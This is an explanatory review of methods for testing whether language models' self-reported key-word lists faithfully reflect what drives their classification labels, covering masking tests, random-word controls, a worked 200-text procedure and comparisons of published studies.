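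The score therefore depends partly on how easily the text can be rewritten. Tan and colleagues give the example of a review that reads "This movie is" followed by three masked words, which three words of praise are enough to make positive. If the review continues "I am definitely not recommending it to anyone!", the same replacements may not be enough. Replacing three words that GPT-4o chose under direct prompting reversed the classification of 93% of the short Amazon reviews but only 44% of the full film reviews. This gap alone does not show that GPT-4o chose worse words in the long reviews.

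Comparing models is difficult for a similar reason. Llama 3 70B generally had higher rates than GPT-4o, which Tan and colleagues attribute to its weaker reasoning, which should make its decisions easier to sway. But each model also rewrote the reviews it classified, so its rate depends partly on how it rewrites. Using one model to rewrite the reviews for both classifiers would remove that difference. Comparing two word lists for the same text, model and k is more convincing, because only the choice of words differs. Tan and colleagues compared three prompting methods this way but did not include randomly chosen words. They also report that the model occasionally edited words outside the masks, which a program can detect by comparing the two versions.

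### What can make a score misleading

Deleting a word often doesn't change ChatGPT's stated confidence, so up to 82.6% of the occlusion scores were exactly zero. Huang and colleagues scored each method by the rank correlation between its word scores and the effect of deleting each word. Occlusion scores are that effect by definition, so their correlation should have been 1. It was 0.00 in one setup and −0.02 in the other because many scores tied at zero and the program broke the ties at random. Since even occlusion scored about zero, a low correlation in this test can't show that another method's word scores are wrong. On RoBERTa, an older classifier whose predictions change more gradually, the same correlation averages about 0.5.

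Deleting several words at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the number the model writes can stay the same through several deletions in a row. If the interface returns token probabilities, the label's probability is a better choice for f than the written number.

The model may also fill in the missing words, as Huang and colleagues suspect. "One of the" usually introduces a superlative, so ChatGPT may have filled in something like "best" when given "One of the movies". If so, deleting "greatest" understates its influence, because the surrounding phrase still conveys some of the same information.

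Edited text also differs from the text people normally send to a classifier. Deleting words can make a sentence ungrammatical or join words that were never next to each other. Replacing them with a visible marker avoids this, but "[REDACTED]" may itself suggest secrecy or censorship. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026), a study of how language models infer personality from writing, used a plain underscore to avoid such associations.

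Madsen and colleagues argue that their redactions cause no problem of this kind. In a separate experiment, they had the model redact the text itself, reasoning that a model's own output cannot be unusual input for it. The scores were similar to those obtained when a program redacted the listed words. This is some reassurance about the program's editing, but a model can produce an odd text when instructed to and still classify it oddly. The scores could also be similar because the marker distorts both results in the same way.

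Redundant cues, such as "boring" and "dull" in the same review, are probably the most serious cause of false failures. Sufficiency can help identify them, because "boring" alone would still produce a negative label. Low comprehensiveness with a sufficiency near zero therefore suggests redundancy, while low comprehensiveness with a large sufficiency suggests that the listed words did not drive the label. A sufficiency near zero has to be compared with a baseline, though, because if the model labels an empty text negative, any list will have good sufficiency for a negative review.

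Harbison and Goel had GPT-5.4-mini judge the personality of the writers of 2,468 essays before and after masking the essays' topics and personal details. The masking left mainly function words (such as pronouns and prepositions) and words for emotions and styles of thinking. The correlation between the model's labels and the writers' own questionnaire results fell from 0.220 to 0.121 for conscientiousness, but barely changed for agreeableness (0.151 before masking and 0.150 after). The model may still have used the masked words to judge agreeableness when they were present, and relied on the remaining words when they were not. A correlation over many essays can also stay the same while individual labels change in both directions.

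Redundancy also limits how well any short list can do. Doi and colleagues used occlusion to find the word in each text whose masking most reduced the probability of the label. They did this with two versions of Tulu-2, a model built on Llama 2, for 1,000 short texts each. Masking that word changed the label for 34% of texts with the smaller version and 30% with the larger one. With two possible labels, the label changes only when its probability falls below one half, so if masking the most influential word didn't change it, masking any other single word wouldn't either. Every one-word list would therefore have failed for about two-thirds of the texts. Masking the words that the smaller model itself named changed the label for 12% of texts. That is about a third of what was possible, so comparing it with 100% would understate how well the model did.

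Length can also produce the opposite error, because a model could pass the self-consistency check every time by naming every word in the text. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation would count as faithful but be of little use, and they did not observe it in practice. Milder versions are harder to notice. If one method returns three words and another returns three four-word phrases, masking the phrases removes four times as much text. Even with single words, masking every occurrence of a repeated word removes more words than the list contains. Comparisons should therefore match the number of masked positions as well as the length of the list.

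### The objection to testing self-explanations this way

*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026), argues that the existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. It starts from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests: two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, one model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, and each part of the input contributes independently. Language models, in the paper's view, violate all three.

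A language model can return different labels and explanations for the same input. It can also react to changes that a person would consider irrelevant, such as a missing comma. So if a label changes after an edit, the named words may not be the cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may ignore the text and answer from general knowledge, and that it may refuse to respond to altered text or exploit artificial patterns in it.

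Repeating the classification makes it less likely that random variation will be mistaken for an effect of masking the named words. Suppose a model gives a borderline review a different label in 10% of runs, and masking the words has no effect. A test with a single run would wrongly show that the words matter 10% of the time. If the test instead uses the most common label in five runs, at least three of the five must differ, which happens less than 1% of the time. Repetition is hard to avoid with many current models. Harbison and Goel set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where they could, but the reasoning models in their study didn't allow it. If a text splits evenly between two labels, even five runs won't give a reliable result, so it is better to report such texts separately.

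Making other edits of the same size helps with prompt sensitivity. If masking three random words changes the label as often as masking the three named ones, there is no reason to single out the named words. Rewording the prompt also helps, because an effect that appears with only one wording is more likely to be an accident of that wording. Repeating the same test does not help. If removing any comma reliably changes a review's label, five runs will produce five changed labels and lead to the same wrong conclusion each time. Neither repetition nor rewording stops the model from guessing missing words or using redundant cues.

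The objection is convincing against a single run on a single prompt with no comparison, but it seems too strong as a rejection of removal tests in general. To show that some words affect the label more than others, a test only needs to find that masking the named words changes more labels than masking other words does. It does not need to assume that similar decisions come from similar reasoning, or that words act independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves write that a prediction staying the same after the named features are removed can count as evidence that the explanation was unfaithful. They present no experiment of their own to show how often the problems they describe would reverse a result.

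Another response is to use a test that doesn't need placeholders. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. A version for key words would show an observer an edited review with and without the model's list for the original, and compare how often the observer predicts the model's new label. The comparison is needed because an observer can often guess the label from the review alone. The result depends on the observer's skill and on the choice of related inputs.

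### Controls

The comparison with random words is older than chat models. DeYoung and colleagues gave words random importance scores, averaged the results over ten runs and reported them beside those of the real methods. When the inputs were pairs of sentences, words chosen by one classifier's attention weights (which control how much it draws on each position) scored 0.105 on comprehensiveness, not far above the 0.081 for random words. On sufficiency, where lower is better, they scored 0.583, which was worse than the 0.487 for random words. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) uses the same kind of control, but its version of sufficiency involves retraining the classifier on the chosen words, which a user of a black-box model can't do.

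Random words are a weak control because many of them will be "the" or "of". A stricter control draws only from content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). A list that outperforms random words but not random content words may show only that the model can identify content words.

### A procedure for 200 texts

The following procedure tests a batch of 200 texts with three key words each. It uses the label-flip rate, which you can compute for any model that returns a label.

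1. Draw the texts at random from those that the classifier handles in practice. Before looking at any results, fix the prompt, the placeholder and whether "unknown" counts as a changed label.
2. Classify each text five times in separate sessions, asking for the label alone. Take the most common label as the reference, and ask for the three words in a follow-up turn to a run that gave it.
3. Make three edited copies of each text. In one, mask the named words. In another, mask the same number of random words from the rest of the text. In the last, mask the same number of random content words from the rest.
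4. Classify each copy five times in new sessions with the same prompt, and classify the unedited text five more times to see how often its label changes by itself.
5. For each version, count the texts whose most common label differs from the reference.

This takes 26 calls per text, or 5,200 in all. At the prices assumed earlier, the batch costs about $2 for 213-word reviews, plus $13 if the model writes 500 hidden tokens per call.

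Here is an invented result:

| Version | Labels changed, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited text, classified again | 4 | 2% |
| Random words masked | 10 | 5% |
| Random content words masked | 22 | 11% |
| Named words masked | 58 | 29% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Because both edits apply to the same 200 texts, the uncertainty depends on the texts where the two results differ. Suppose that 14 labels changed under both edits. Then b = 44 changed only when the named words were masked, and c = 8 changed only when the random content words were. With n = 200 texts, the difference and its standard error are

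difference = (b − c) / n = 36 / 200 = 18 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(52 − 6.48) / 200 ≈ 3.4 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 to 25 points. In this invented batch, the named words clearly affected the label more often than other content words did. This is a finding about the model's behaviour, and it does not show that the list describes the model's internal computation.

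The interval accounts only for chance variation in which texts were in the batch. A different prompt could give a different result, so the procedure is worth repeating with at least one other wording. The result also applies to the batch as a whole, not to each list in it. To judge the list for one text, a user would need to draw many random sets of words from that text, since a single set may happen to include an important word or miss them all.

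The 142 texts whose labels did not change need more tests before their lists can be called wrong. Giving the model only the three named words shows whether they are enough to produce the reference label, and giving it three random content words instead shows how often that happens by chance. It also helps to count the texts in which some set of three words could have changed the label. Trying every set of three takes 816 calls for an 18-word sentence, which is feasible for a few examples. A 213-word review has about 1.6 million such sets, so the three words with the highest occlusion scores have to serve as a rough substitute.

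## What the tests have found

The published tests are simpler than this procedure, and their results conflict. When Huang and colleagues deleted the words ChatGPT had named, its label changed about as often as when they deleted the words LIME had picked. But Fayyaz and colleagues found two small open models whose labels changed less often when the named words were missing than when random words were. Most of the tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. The reasons for the conflict matter more because they can also distort tests of current models.

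### Lists compared with LIME and occlusion

Huang and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023 on 100 sentences from film reviews. They deleted about a fifth of the words from each sentence, choosing them in four ways. For the first three columns of numbers, they prompted ChatGPT to give the label first, and for the last column, to give the words first.

| Source of the deleted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Labels flipped | Labels flipped, words first |
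|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's plain list | 0.11 | 0.25 | 31% | 34% |
| ChatGPT's highest word scores | 0.11 | 0.30 | 29% | 32% |
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 31% | 40% |
| Occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 17% | 29% |

When the model gave the label before the words, its plain list flipped labels as often as LIME and 14 percentage points more often than occlusion. The 14-point gap is probably real, since it is about 2.3 times its standard error if the samples are treated as independent. When the model gave the words first, LIME flipped labels 6 points more often than the list, but with 100 sentences that gap is too small to rule out chance.

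A tie with LIME is a good result for a list that comes in the same reply as the label, since LIME took an average of 183 calls per sentence. Huang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's own word scores could replace LIME and require less computation. They are more cautious about plain lists, which were best on some measures but not all. The comparison also didn't test deleting random words. Deleting the words chosen by occlusion flipped 17% of labels, which suggests that removing a fifth of a sentence does not flip many labels by itself, but deleting random content words might have come closer to 31%.

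The label seldom depended on one word. When ChatGPT gave its label before scoring the words, deleting the word it scored highest flipped 7% of labels, compared with 10% for LIME's top word and 14% for occlusion's. Occlusion ranks words by the effect of deleting them, so its rate should be the highest, but 14% is still low. Huang and colleagues cite an average of about 25% for the older classifier RoBERTa.

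### Whether the methods name the same words

The four sets of words scored about equally well, but Huang and colleagues found high disagreement between every pair of methods about which words mattered. Earlier work on classifiers had also found such disagreement, but some of the methods in that work were clearly more faithful than others, so a user could choose the best one. With ChatGPT, the scores gave no reason to prefer one set of words.

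Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. Their measures may be too crude to separate good lists from bad ones, since ChatGPT's stated confidence often stays the same when words are removed. Or all the methods may be mediocre, and none of them found a much better choice of words that may exist. The many occlusion scores of exactly zero directly support the first explanation, but the second is also possible.

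Randl and colleagues compared the phrases that models named with attributions computed from the models' internals. They tested two small Gemma models and Llama 3 8B on 200 titles of official food recalls and 200 snippets of film reviews. The models had to assign each recall one of six hazards, such as biological contamination or allergens, and classify each review as positive or negative.

To compare a phrase with a set of attribution scores, the researchers gave every token in the phrase the same high score and every other token a score near zero, then calculated the correlation across the tokens of each text. On the food recalls, the named phrases correlated positively in all three models with Input×Gradient, a method that multiplies each token's gradient by the vector that represents the token. A method that combines gradients with attention weights agreed with the named phrases only in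 Llama 3, and a third method, based on inverted gradients, showed no clear pattern. On the film reviews, the named phrases did not correlate with any of the three methods.

Randl and colleagues think the agreement on food recalls is indirect. If a title contains "salmonella", the word probably has a large gradient because the label depends on it, and a model asked for the important phrase will name it because it is the obvious choice. Its answer and the gradients can then agree even if the answer isn't based on the computation that produced the label. On film reviews, where the evidence is more spread out, the obvious phrase is less likely to be the one with the largest gradients.

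This interpretation fits both tasks, but the comparison matches a phrase against a set of scores, a weakness that Randl and colleagues partly acknowledge. Gradient methods often give high scores to punctuation, which no one would name as a reason for a label, so the correlation can be low even if the model named the most influential content words.

### Lists compared with gradients

Fayyaz and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between key-word lists and gradients in the October 2024 version of their paper. They masked the words each method chose, up to the number people had marked in the same text, and counted how many labels changed. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

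The models could not do the e-SNLI sentence-pair task without further training, so masking had little effect on two of them. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained all three on the task and repeated the test. The models were already 83% to 90% accurate on the medical biographies before training. The table shows the results for the biographies before training and for the sentence pairs after it.

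| Model and texts | Named words | Input×Gradient | Random words | Words people marked | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 19% | 28% | 6% | 44% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 21% | 37% | 16% | 50% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B, biographies | 37% | 29% | 5% | 41% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B, sentence pairs | 16% | 41% | 27% | 50% | 69% |
| Llama 2 7B, sentence pairs | 33% | 46% | 27% | 50% | 57% |
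| Llama 3 8B, sentence pairs | 22% | 46% | 28% | 51% | 81% |

The biographies are closer to ordinary use, because the models were unaltered and good at the task. Here Mistral and Llama 3 named words that mattered far more than random ones. Llama 2's words beat random ones by only 5 points, or about five texts, since the percentages imply roughly 110 biographies. Input×Gradient did better than the models' own lists for Mistral and Llama 2. Llama 3's list beat Input×Gradient by 8 points, but that could be chance in a sample of this size.

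On the sentence pairs, Input×Gradient won clearly with all three models. For Llama 3, it led by 24 points on 300 pairs, about six times the standard error. The words Mistral named did 11 points worse than random ones, which is also hard to attribute to chance.

A result below random does not necessarily mean that Mistral named unimportant words, because the random choice always filled its quota, while a reply containing words that weren't in the text left fewer words to mask. Fayyaz and colleagues had already found that trained models often returned too few usable words. A user who receives such a list is no better off, but the problem is partly a failure to follow instructions, which would be less common in a model that follows them well.

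Fayyaz and colleagues found smaller differences in the same direction on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, than on the biographies. After training, the average over the three models on FEVER was 9% for the named words, 12% for Input×Gradient and 7% for random words. The corresponding averages for the biographies were 13%, 17% and 3%. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that attribution from inside the model is more faithful than prompting. They suggest this is because attribution uses the model's internal processes, while a prompted model may give a plausible answer without access to them.

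In all nine combinations of trained model and dataset, words marked by people who had never seen the classifiers affected the label more often than the words the models listed. This is partly because people marked evidence for the correct label, which a trained model usually gives. Input×Gradient and the plain gradient also did worse than the human choices, except with Mistral, where the plain gradient tied on the sentence pairs and both methods did slightly better on the biographies.

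Randl and colleagues found less difference between methods. They masked each text in steps of 20% of its tokens, first from the most important to the least and then in the opposite order. If a method is faithful, the label should change early in the first case and late in the second. On food recalls, many labels changed early with every method. The named phrases, the human marks and the inverted gradients did best overall. On film reviews, the named phrases and the gradient methods performed about equally, while the human marks did better with the two larger models.

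Masking in such large steps may have hidden some differences. Food recall titles average 95 characters, or very roughly 24 tokens, so each step masks about five tokens. Film snippets average 344 characters, so each step masks about 17. If the model named a phrase of three or four tokens in a snippet, the first step masked many random tokens along with it, and the test measured their combined effect.

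Randl and colleagues found no advantage for gradients, but they did not conclude that the models had described their own processes. The human marks were also faithful, so the researchers argue that a model's list does well because it resembles what a person would choose. Fayyaz and colleagues' results for the human marks support this explanation.

### A more favourable result

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, are more positive about key-word lists. They had models classify texts by sentiment and look for signs of forced labour. They compared the models' lists with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the model's layers and divides it among the input tokens. The models' lists were closer to the words people had marked, and about as faithful as this method.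 A revised version of the paper covers Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

The lists' results depended on the order of masking. A plain list doesn't rank its words, so a test that masks them one after another has to supply an order. The lists did best with a greedy order, which puts first the words whose masking has the largest effect, and did worse when the same words were masked in random order. The greedy order relies on the model's responses to masked text, much as occlusion does, and a user who has only the list lacks that information. The random order is therefore a better guide to what the list provides by itself.

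The attribution method also gave high scores to formatting tokens. A prompted classifier receives instructions, line breaks and chat markers along with the text, and any of these can influence the output. An attribution method that picks them may be right about the model, just as LIME was right about the message headers in the newsgroup classifier. But people never mark a line break as evidence, so such a method will agree less with human marks than a list of words from the text. It may also do worse in a masking test if masking the formatting tokens has little effect on the model's label. The list is more useful in either case for a user who wants to know which words of a review mattered.

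### Tests of whether the model can still answer

Madsen and colleagues set a harder test, in which a list passed only if the model could no longer classify the text without the named words. They published the scores as bar charts and described the main patterns in words. The models were Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. The four datasets differ widely in size and kind:

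- IMDB has 25,000 film reviews to classify by sentiment.
- RTE has 277 pairs of texts, and the model decides whether the first supports the second.
- MCTest has 600 multiple-choice questions about short stories.
- bAbI-1 has 1,000 simple artificial stories with questions about where someone is.

Llama 2 70B gave faithful lists on RTE and bAbI-1 but not on the film reviews or MCTest. Only two words matter in each bAbI-1 story, the person and the place, which explains the model's success there. If a story says where Mary went, the model cannot answer once her name and the place are removed. A film review usually contains more evidence than anyone would put in a short list.

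The smaller Llama 2 and Falcon models did very poorly, but Mistral 7B was far better than every other model, including models several times its size, at naming the decisive words in film reviews. Madsen and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Mistral may have named more words, since its runs to list the words took 49 times as long as its classification runs, the highest ratio in the study. But some of the extra output may have been unwanted explanations. Mistral may also have been more likely to answer "unknown" when words were redacted.

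Falcon 40B did much better when it had to return the review with the important words redacted than when it had to list them. In this format it outperformed the other models on film reviews and MCTest. A model can therefore be poor at listing the decisive words but still able to remove them. Copying a text with gaps may be easier, and the program does not have to match a list against the original.

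Asking Llama 2 70B about "you" or "a human" instead of using the neutral wording had little effect on its faithfulness or classification accuracy on any of the four tasks. Madsen and colleagues had thought that "you" might make a difference if the model could predict its own behaviour.

In the printed examples, the wording changes in every step, so a model that explained what a human would need also classified the text as a human would. This tests whether the wording affects consistency. A better test of whether a model distinguishes its own reasons from a person's would have the model classify each text once and then give both lists of words. The test would then check which list predicts the effect of masking. Texts that the model and people label differently would be especially useful, because the two lists ought to differ there.

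Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general, because their faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the kind of explanation. A user who checks a model's word lists on one task therefore learns little about how faithful they will be on the next.

### Agreement with words that people marked

Several of these tests also compared the lists with the words people had marked. This agreement measures plausibility, so it cannot show that a list is faithful. It is still worth knowing because a list that is only plausible can look right to most readers.

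Fayyaz and colleagues used the F1 score, which is the percentage of the model's words that people also marked when the model names exactly as many words as people did. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55 and 59 in the first version of their paper, so people had also marked more than half of the words it named. Random words scored 27 on the sentence pairs and 22 on the biographies.

That version concluded that prompted lists were closer to human marks than attribution was, but the difference came mostly from the biographies. There, Llama 3 8B's best prompted lists scored 59 and its best attribution method scored 39. On the sentence pairs, both scored 45. Mistral's lists led by 7 points on the biographies and 1 point on the sentence pairs.

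The October version reached the opposite conclusion, especially for trained models. Training Llama 3 8B on the sentence pairs raised the Input×Gradient score from 44.6 to 49.2 but lowered the score of the prompted lists from 43.1 to 30.0. The lists' new score is barely better than the 27 for random words, although the model had become much better at the task.

The gradient method probably improved because its scores depend on which words affect the classifier's output. Before training, Llama 3 classified only 38% of the sentence pairs correctly, so its gradients could hardly highlight the words people use to judge the pairs. The prompted list didn't have this limitation because the prompt supplied the correct label.

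The reason the prompted lists got worse is less clear. In the first version, the models had trained for five passes over the data, and agreement had mostly stayed the same or improved. The masking tests in the October version used models trained for ten passes. Longer training to produce only labels may have damaged the models' ability to produce lists.

The other studies support the first version's conclusion. Randl and colleagues asked models for as many phrases as people had marked and found that the models' phrases correlated better with the human marks than attribution methods did. The correlation was clearly positive on food recalls but varied widely on film reviews, because the model sometimes named exactly the marked phrase and sometimes one that did not overlap with it. The attribution methods did not correlate with the human marks on the reviews.

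Brandl and Eberle measured agreement by kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people mark three words in a 20-word text and a model names three words, two of which are the same. The model and the people agree on 18 of the 20 words, because they also agree on the 16 that neither chose. The observed agreement is therefore 0.90. Two random choices of three words would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 of the words on average, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. The F1 score for the same list is 0.67.

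When both lists have the same number of words, kappa equals the correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no marks. Randl and colleagues' correlations are therefore close to kappa for the named phrases, but not for the attribution methods, which give each token a different score. F1 scores are on a different scale because random words score above zero, by an amount that depends on how many words people marked. This difference alone would make comparing the numbers across studies misleading.

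### Why the results conflict

The largest source of conflict among the results is probably whether the model could do the task. Before training, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the sentence pairs that Fayyaz and colleagues gave them. A model that gives nearly every input the same label is unlikely to change it when words are masked. Even masking every word changed none of Mistral's labels. The near-zero scores before training therefore show that the models classified poorly, and they are not evidence about the quality of the word lists.

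Masking words limits the score even for a competent model, because the model has to give some label to a text with no words left, and that label may match the original. Randl and colleagues found that Gemma 2B called every fully masked food recall "biological". It had already given that label to 30% of the titles, so full masking could change at most 70% of its labels. On the film reviews, which had only two possible labels, full masking changed about half. Llama 3 detected that the text was missing in 83% of the masked food recalls but only 19% of the masked reviews. The same list of words could therefore score very differently depending on the number of labels and how the model responds to a fully masked text.

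Dropping misclassified texts does not solve this problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 sentence pairs for each of three labels, and a model always answers "entailment". If a researcher keeps only the 100 pairs it classifies correctly, masking words still never changes its answer. Filtering makes a larger difference when a model is reasonably accurate and its errors fall on ambiguous texts, where small edits easily change the label. Madsen and colleagues and Brandl and Eberle kept only correctly classified texts, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues kept them all.

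The filter has a more direct effect on agreement with human marks. People marked the evidence for the correct label, so a faithful list for a wrong label should contain different words. Keeping misclassified texts therefore lowers agreement for a method that follows the model closely, but not for a prompted list if the prompt supplies the correct label, as it did in Fayyaz and colleagues' comparison. This may partly explain why their first version found prompting closer to human marks than attribution, and why training the models helped attribution so much.

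Text length matters because longer texts usually contain more redundant evidence. A food recall title has only one or two marked phrases, and masking them often removes everything that identifies the hazard. Removing a few words from a whole film review leaves others that support the same label. This fits Llama 2 70B's results, which were good where a few words decided the answer and poor on film reviews. Mistral did well on the same reviews, so length is not the only factor.

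The studies also removed different numbers of words. Huang and colleagues deleted about a fifth of each sentence. Fayyaz and colleagues masked no more words than people had marked, and possibly fewer when a reply contained words that weren't in the text. Madsen and colleagues masked as many as the model chose to name. The flip rates of 31% in Huang and colleagues' study and 16% in Fayyaz and colleagues' may depend more on the number of words removed, and on the task, than on how well each model chose them.

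Whether lists are "as faithful as attribution" depends on which attribution method the researchers used. LIME and occlusion relied on ChatGPT's rounded confidence numbers, which often did not change when words were deleted. Gradients do not have this problem, and the lists did worst against gradients in trained classifiers. Relevance propagation assigned part of its score to formatting tokens. A list can tie with an attribution method because the list is good or because the method is poor in that setting, so comparing the list with random content words is often more informative than a tie.

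The tests on biographies before training seem the best guide to ordinary use, because the models could do the task, the number of masked words was fixed, and the comparison included random words. They suggest that a model's list usually contains some words that matter but omits others that a person would have found. The tests on sentence pairs after training are weaker evidence about commercial models, since few users train a classifier in a way that might damage its ability to answer a simple question about the text.

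### Larger and newer models

In the tests by Madsen and colleagues, larger models generally gave more faithful explanations, although Falcon was an exception in some cases. The tests don't show whether even larger models would list the words reliably. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended their earlier work to three classification tasks and to models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They again found that the phrases a model names largely agree with human judgement but do not fully or accurately follow the model's decision process. They describe these phrases as the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

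Results for larger models were more encouraging in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which tested a different kind of explanation. Models had to edit a text so that their own label for it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, and their edits overlapped more with the words that people had marked. The paper attributes this to larger models being better at identifying the evidence behind their own decisions.

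Another possible reason is that larger models write better edits and probably also classify more as people do. A model with general knowledge of how people express approval can rewrite a complaint as praise, and a good classifier will then label the result positive. Both steps can succeed without any knowledge specific to the model itself. The improvement helps a user who wants an edit that changes the label, but it does not show that the same models would list the right words.

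Brandl and Eberle's tests of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 provide some evidence about the word lists themselves for models from 2025. Neither model is comparable to the largest commercial models of 2026, which none of the five studies in the table below tested. A stronger model should make fewer formatting errors and should rarely give every text the same label, so these two causes of low scores in the older tests should matter less. Redundant evidence in long texts will remain a problem, because it comes from the texts.

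| Study | Models | Texts | Words removed | Misclassified texts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ChatGPT (2023) | 100 film-review sentences | About a fifth of the sentence | No exclusion reported | Lists about level with LIME; methods disagree on the words |
| Madsen and colleagues | Llama 2 (7B, 70B), Falcon (7B, 40B), Mistral 7B | 25,000 film reviews; 277 text pairs; 600 story questions; 1,000 artificial stories | As many as the model named | Dropped | Faithfulness depends on model and task; "you" and "a human" give similar results |
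| Randl and colleagues | Gemma 1.1 (2B, 7B), Llama 3 8B | 200 food recall titles; 200 film-review snippets | Steps of 20% of the tokens | No exclusion reported | Phrases resemble human marks; no general agreement with gradients or attention |
| Fayyaz and colleagues, October 2024 version | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B | Sentence pairs, fact-checking claims and medical biographies | At most as many as people had marked | Kept | Gradients more faithful than lists after training |
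| Brandl and Eberle, revised version | Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Sentiment and forced-labour texts | Named words, in greedy or random order | Dropped | Lists closer to human marks than relevance propagation and about as faithful; weaker in random order |

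## Whether the list can report the computation behind the label

In the tests on trained classifiers, the words marked by people who had never seen the models mostly affected the label more often than the words the models named. A reader can therefore find influential words without access to the model, and a model may find them in the same way. But the network that writes the list also produced the label, and within a conversation it can still use much of its earlier computation. Tan and colleagues' complaint that direct prompting ignores the internal mechanism therefore seems too strong if it is meant to apply always.

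### What the model can draw on

Suppose a model has just written "negative" and is about to write the first key word. Its context contains the text of the instructions, the review and the label. In each layer, the model also stores vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, which attention reads at later positions. These include the vectors for the last token of the prompt, where the model computed the probability of each label.

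The stored vectors are not a full record of that computation. In an attention step, a position receives a weighted sum

o = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the value vector of token i and αᵢ is the weight it gets. The weights would be a rough guide to which words the label position drew on, but later positions have no direct access to them and can read only vectors computed from the sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each value is a single number, −2 for "boring", −1 for "dull" and 0 for everything else. Weights of 0.4 on "boring" and 0.2 on "dull" give a sum of −1, and so do weights of 0.2 and 0.6. A later position that reads only the sum can't tell which word contributed more. Real vectors have thousands of components, so more information about the source probably survives, but the model would have to have learned how to recover it.

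The order of the layers also limits what the model can report. Each layer reads what the same layer stored at earlier positions. If the model computes the label "negative" only in its upper layers, only the upper layers at later positions can read information about that computation, which leaves few layers to turn it into a word.

The activations also contain no direct answer to the question that removal tests ask, because they all come from the unaltered review.

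If the question is asked later in the same conversation, the model still has access to the activations from its classification. Even if the provider deletes the stored activations and processes the transcript again, the model computes essentially the same activations, because those at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. However, the model loses access to any hidden reasoning that the provider removes between turns.

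### Two explanations of the same list

A model could use its stored activations to find the words that drove the label, or it could ignore them and infer from the review which words a person would call important. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes this as the difference between a report that depends on internal states hidden from outside observers and general inference from public evidence. An example of the first kind is a person reporting that they are hungry, which they can tell without observing their own behaviour.

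A correct answer does not show which of the two happened. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer.

The review "A terrible film" has the same problem. The model names "terrible" whether it reports on its computation or infers the answer from the text, and masking the word changes the label either way, so testing thousands of similar reviews would not show which it is doing. We can tell the two explanations apart only when the label depends on something a reader wouldn't expect. The first and third cases below are invented, and the second is the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers.

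| Text and label | What the label depends on | List inferred from the text | List based on the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A terrible film", negative | "terrible" | "terrible" | "terrible" |
| Message about religion, atheism | "Posting", in the header | "God", "belief" | "Posting" |
| Mild praise for a film by a director the model associates with flops, negative | The director's name | Whatever sounds least enthusiastic | The director's name |

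Some earlier results fit inference better. For example, Llama 2 gave similar lists for "you" and "a human", and Llama 3 agreed less with human marks after training. Neither result rules out the other explanation.

In an intermediate case, the model may compute something like "probably bad" when it processes the director's name. Both the label and the later list can draw on this result, without the model using any record of how it chose the label. The list would then be right about an unusual cause because the same weights processed the same text both times. For someone auditing a classifier, this is nearly as good as a report of the computation, but it would fail if the model computed "probably bad" from the name and the label didn't depend on it.

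A researcher with access to the model's weights could test whether the list reports the computation behind the label or comes only from rereading the review. They could change the activations at the position where the model produces the label, so that the label depends on a different word. The list should change too if it reports that computation, but if it comes only from rereading the review, it should stay the same unless the label itself changes.

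### When the words come before the label

If the model writes the words first and gives no confidence score, the probability of the reply is

P(reply | prompt) = P(words | prompt) · P(label | prompt, words)

so the list is now part of the input that produces the label and may influence it.

A researcher can check whether the label depends on the list by keeping the review, putting different words at the start of the model's reply, and letting the model continue to the label. This requires an interface that lets the user write the start of the reply. Agarwal and colleagues describe similar tests that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023 for written reasoning, which cut the reasoning short or add mistakes to it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on what it wrote.

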